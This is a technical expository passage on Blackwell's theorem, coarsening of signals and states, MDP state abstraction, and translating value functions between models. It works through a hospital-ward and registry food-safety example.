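Here σ(d | s) is the probability of signal d in state s, and κ(d, d′) is the probability of turning d into d′. A coarsening is a deterministic garbling, in which a given original label always turns into the same coarse label. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as three equivalent conditions: the second experiment is a garbling of the first; every strategy possible with the second is also possible with the first; and every Bayesian decision maker, whatever their prior probabilities and losses, does at least as well with the first.

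The easy direction is that a finer signal can't be worse than a coarse one, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the argument. Someone with the finer signal can garble it into the coarse one, follow whatever rule they would have used with that, and get the same expected result. The same holds for acts, since an agent who can tell f4 from f6 can still pick an unsafe food at random.

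The other direction took longer to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it only for two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reports their result and gives a new proof without that limit. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument. The strategies that the first experiment allows form a convex set. If the second experiment is not a garbling of the first, it allows some strategy outside that set, and a plane separates that strategy from the set. The coefficients of the plane give a prior and a set of payoffs under which a decision maker earns more with the second experiment.

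For partitions, we can see the second direction directly. If one partition is not a coarsening of another, it separates some pair of states that the other merges. Suppose those two states are equally likely and there is a prize for naming the true one. Someone with the first partition always wins, while someone with the second wins half the time. When two partitions cross-cut, each is more useful than the other in some such contest, so neither is better in general.

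Suppose a plate arrives with one of the six foods at the usual frequencies. A waiter sees only the food's class and can serve the plate or replace it with a safe meal. The table gives the average loss per meal if the waiter makes the best choice for each class.

| What the waiter sees | Replacement costs 5 | Replacement costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The food itself | 1.22 | 10.05 |
| The ward's class | 1.22 | 10.45 |
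| The registry's class | 1.27 | 10.05 |
| Safe or unsafe | 2.00 | 19.80 |
| Nothing | 5.00 | 19.80 |

The waiter should replace f5 when a replacement is cheap and serve it when a replacement is expensive. The ward's class leads him to replace it, because it groups f5 with f4, and the registry's class leads him to serve it. The shared label is never better than either class. In the second column, serving an unsafe meal causes an average loss of 49.5, just less than the cost of replacing it, so he serves everything and the label is worth nothing.

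The theorem concerns coarsening the *signal*. Rauh and colleagues show that coarsening the *state* before the signal arises can help. Suppose states 0 and 1 each have probability 3/8 and state 2 has probability 1/4. A sensor never lights up in state 0, lights up two-thirds of the time in state 1, and always lights up in state 2. An agent names state 1 or state 2 and scores a point if right, so it can't score in state 0. Its best expected score with this sensor is 3/8. If a new sensor instead lights up a third of the time in both state 0 and state 1, which is the old sensor's average over the two, the best score rises to 1/2. The new sensor no longer distinguishes 0 from 1, a difference the agent had little use for, but it separates 1 from 2 better. This doesn't help the shared model, because its labels are functions of the offices' own labels and so coarsen the signal.

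### Losing a value without losing a decision

A model can merge states of very different value and still lead to the right decision. Suppose the only decision comes after the meal, and the right response to anybody who is not well is to call a doctor, who will treat them if they are alive and certify the death if they are not. The shared model always leads to that response, although it doesn't show how bad the situation is.

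Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put such cases in order for *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent's acts affect both the next state and a reward. They defined five rules for merging states, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise with the main results:

| What merged states must have in common | Is the merged model's best policy still best in the detailed one? |
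|---|---|
| The same rewards and the same chances of moving to each merged state | yes |
| The same value for every act, under every policy | yes |
| The same value for every act, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes |
| The same best act, with the same value | yes |
| The same best act | not always |

A *policy* here is a rule that chooses an act in every state.

The rule in the last row lets us merge mild illness, severe illness and death, because all three have the same best act, "call a doctor". But if the agent also chooses the meal, the foods f4 and f6 lead to the same merged state, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. The rule in the row above forbids the merge, because calling a doctor is worth far less to someone who has died. So an agent can merge states that need the same response as long as no earlier decision affects which of them occurs.

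Learning the value of each act by trial and error is more demanding. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, finds a best policy under the first three rules. Under the fourth, its estimates may never settle unless the agent's way of choosing acts stays fixed while it learns.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that if any two merged states differ by at most ε in the optimal value of each act, the merged model's best policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, where the highest possible value is 10.

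Their condition covers every pair of states in a class, so it doesn't carry over to a join unchanged. If two models both satisfy it with ε = 0.01 and a chain of two merges connects any two states in a joined class, the join satisfies it only with ε = 0.02, and the bound doubles to 4. With chains of five merges, the bound is 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

When a shared model is exactly consistent and the value is constant on its cells, using the model makes no decision worse. Two detailed acts that it merges produce outcomes in the same cell for any setting of the background factors, so they have the same value, and the model also gives the right value for each class of acts. This guarantee doesn't apply to the merged suppliers in the canteen, because that model averages over acts with different effects.

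### Changing one of the models

One remedy is to add the value to a model as a variable. If the ward adds a variable V for how good the outcome is, V must have a definite value for each outcome class, so the ward has to split {y3,y4}. It must then also split {f4,f5}, because f4 and f5 no longer have the same effects. The join of the ward's new model with the unchanged registry has the outcome classes {y1}, {y2,y3} and {y4}, and the food classes {f1,f2,f3}, {f4} and {f5,f6}. The join's spread is 9, and an agent using it chooses correctly between f4 and f6.

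If the registry makes the change instead, the join separates out mild illness but still merges severe illness with death, leaving a spread of 90. The offices should therefore start by undoing the merge with the larger spread. Here that merge is also easier to undo, because the ward only has to note whether an emergency patient is alive, while the registry would have to grade every illness. If both offices make the change, the spread is zero.

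The ward's new model has more classes to record and more effects to learn. The ward could keep its old classes and give V an average value, −95.6 for an emergency, but that is wrong by 85.6 every time somebody serves f5. Splitting the classes also works for only one value function at a time. A person who cares about days in hospital may need other splits, and a model that works for everyone's values may end up being the detailed one. Ignoring f5 avoids the extra recording and separates death from mild illness, but it values severe illness wrongly, by 90 if it counts as death and by 9 if it counts as mild illness.

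### Using the shared model for what it can answer

The offices can also keep the shared model and restrict its use. For each class of acts, they write down the range of values it can lead to. Safe food always gives 0, and unsafe food gives between −100 and −1. The ranges don't overlap, so the model is enough to decide between any safe food and any unsafe one. If safe food cost 30 more, its value would be −30, which is inside the range for unsafe food, and the right choice would depend on which unsafe food is on offer. An agent who averages over the unsafe foods would buy the safe meal even when the alternative is f6, and lose 29.

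When the agent can't get an answer from the shared model, it goes back to the original ones. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of labour between one coarse model and one detailed model. The agent first tries every coarse act in the coarse model, which takes little compute to run. It keeps every act whose reward is within 2(e + s) of the best and discards the rest as clearly bad. A standard search in the detailed model then chooses among the acts that remain. The margin includes a factor of 2 because comparing two acts can involve the error twice.

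Dyer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated epidemic in which the agent locks down one community to keep infections low. The coarse model grouped the communities into larger ones. With 20 coarse runs and 100 detailed ones, the method did better than searching the detailed model alone, provided the threshold for keeping an act was small enough. They note that the guarantee depends on e and s, which may be unknown in practice.

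Even with both errors known, the rule can be too cautious. For the foods, 2(e + s) is 99, and the value of unsafe food, taken as its midpoint of −50.5, is within 99 of the value of safe food. The rule therefore keeps the unsafe foods, even though the ranges show that the agent can discard all of them whenever a safe one is available. This happens because the rule applies the same worst-case error to every act, while each class has its own range.

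Falling back on the original models works best if the offices combine their answers. The ward knows that the value of serving f5 is between −100 and −10, and the registry knows that it is between −10 and −1. The only value in both ranges is −10, which is correct. But both offices then have to answer each time, and a shared model was supposed to let either work alone.

### Translating the values directly

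The third remedy skips the shared model and carries the value function directly from one model into the other. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to do this for an artificial agent whose goal refers to the states of a model that the agent later replaces. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects.

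His solution is a function φ from the new states to the old ones. It can be random, mapping a new state to several old states with certain probabilities. The value of a new state is then the average value of those old states, weighted by probability. To find φ, a program adjusts it and a function in the opposite direction so that each model can reproduce the other's behavior as closely as possible. For every act, the program translates a state, runs the other model for one step, translates the result back, and compares it with the first model's prediction. It also compares the two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings. The program minimizes the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergences.

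De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, but it turns out to have five. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle square corresponded about equally to the old second and third squares. As hoped, the right-hand square kept its value of 1 and the others had 0.

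He calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, is too slow for large ones, and found several solutions depending on the starting point. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Without something fixed like this, a translation based on structure alone can go badly wrong. In both the ward's and the registry's models, two food classes leave people well, one leads to a second outcome and one to a third. Structure alone lets us match those last two outcomes either way round, and one of the matches gives death the value of a mild illness.

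The offices can use their correspondence to prevent this, and a simpler translation based on how often classes occur together shows the benefit. Suppose the ward values its classes at 0, −1 and −95.6. The registry's "dead" always corresponds to an emergency, so it gets −95.6. Its {y2,y3} corresponds to the ward's mild illness in 95.1% of cases and to an emergency in 4.9%, so it gets the weighted average, −5.6. The correct values are −100 and −1.4, but the order is right, and the registry would still serve f6 rather than f4. So a one-way translation can keep a distinction that every exact common coarsening must erase.

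The distinction between mild illness and an emergency is lost when values are repeatedly translated between the ward and the registry. If the ward now takes its values from the registry in the same way, mild illness is worth −5.6 and an emergency −91.2. Each translation shrinks the gap to 95.1% of its previous size, so after about 90 translations the gap is less than 1. Both values approach −49.5, the average for everyone who is not well, which is the value the shared model would have given them at the start.
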